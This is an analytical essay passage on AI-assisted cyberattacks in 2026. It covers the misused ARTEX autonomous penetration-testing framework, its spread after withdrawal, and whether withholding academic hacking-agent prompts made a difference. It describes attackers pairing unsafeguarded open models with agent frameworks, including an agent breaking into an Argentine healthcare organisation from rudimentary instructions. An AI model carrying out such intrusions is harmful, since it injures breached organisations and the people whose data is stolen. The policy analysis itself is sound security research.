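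By July 2026, open models were approaching the leading ones in security work, and underground markets were selling models without safeguards, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But in September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

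On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining automated frameworks with "cheap, capable open models" or with access bought from illegal resellers (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Developers had designed the frameworks for authorised mock attacks. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

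The NCSC also said that the tools in these frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But it said the frameworks provided "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. These statements are compatible because someone who could already break into one company may now be able to try hundreds.

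ARTEX attracted more attention than any other framework. A developer calling himself Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, and said he had intended it for authorised testing. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that he has been identified as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) states that attackers had begun using it by August. Their campaigns included thefts from South Korean financial institutions of personal information on about 67,000 people.

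The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but the tool kept spreading. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, reports that the developer called the attacks "entirely counter to my original intent" and that several other people were still distributing copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596, or about 90%, first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so the count does not measure attacks.

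Keeping ARTEX private from the start might still have helped. Attackers already had capable models and other frameworks, yet many adopted ARTEX within weeks. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. Shevlane and Dafoe expected ready-made code to have this effect. But the NCSC named five other frameworks and said such tools "come and go", so some of ARTEX's users would probably have found a substitute.

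The attacks also suggest that skilful prompting matters less than it did. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions. The attacker picked the target and relied on the framework and the model for the rest, and the agent broke in after 90 minutes. Most attackers using ARTEX chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no obvious safeguards. A prompt that the Illinois group wrote for GPT-4 in 2024 would probably have added little to what the framework and these models could already do.

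### The search for a traced attack

ARTEX came from an engineer, not a university. None of the agencies and companies quoted above attributes an attack to an academic demonstration, and the nearest case, PromptLock, was a false alarm. How much this means depends on how often investigators could recognise such an attack. Suppose they would trace each one to its academic origin with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attacks would all go untraced is then

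(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *q*, the chance that any one attack is noticed. If it were 10%, there would be a 59% chance that five attacks all went unnoticed, but only about a 0.5% chance that fifty did. Finding no trace of attacks is therefore better evidence against widespread use than against a few isolated cases.

The value of *q* also depends on what the attacker took. Researchers could count ARTEX's control panels because a complete program is fairly easy to recognise, but an idea from a paper may leave no trace. Analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build custom software for each job, which makes them harder to identify by their tools. Model developers could search their records for a known prompt, but they cannot see what people type into a model running on a private computer. So probably few attackers are running an academic agent in its original form, but some may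 well have learned from the papers.

Even a complete record of attacks, with none linked to the Illinois agents, would not show that withholding those agents had worked. Stanford's researchers published their agents in full, and none of these accounts links an attack to them either. If attackers ignored the agents they could download, their failure to use the Illinois agents cannot be attributed to secrecy. They may prefer finished tools to research prototypes.

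### What the delay was worth

The best argument for withholding in software rests on the situation in April 2024, when GPT-4 was the only model that had succeeded in Fang and colleagues' experiment and OpenAI controlled access to it. Keeping the prompt private may have deterred curious or mildly malicious people who were unwilling to write their own. The rapid spread of ARTEX suggests that many people will use an attack tool if they are given one. Withholding may also matter more as a norm than as a single decision, since the number of available attack tools would keep growing if every group released a working one.

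However, academic norms could not have restrained ARTEX's developer, whose stated purpose was much the same as the one Stanford's researchers gave for releasing their agents. It is also unclear whether defenders made use of the delay. Software makers issued patches at record rates in 2026, but nothing connects those patches to a prompt withheld two years earlier. The weaknesses mentioned in the NCSC's November statement were old, and organisations could have fixed them at any point.

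The argument against withholding is that it offered little protection and slowed defence. The evidence that it offered little protection is fairly strong, because a similar agent was already public, other groups built more, and newer models made the prompt less important. It is harder to establish that withholding slowed defence. Owners of small systems might have used a free agent to find their own flaws, but no study has measured how many would have. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, attackers may be the first to benefit when somebody releases a capable agent, even if defenders gain more from it later.

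Withholding is more likely to last in biology. The list of key facts that Gopal and colleagues redacted from their Llama 2 study would still help a malicious reader avoid the false answers that took up so much of their participants' time. A better model might reduce that advantage, but no software update could make the list harmless.
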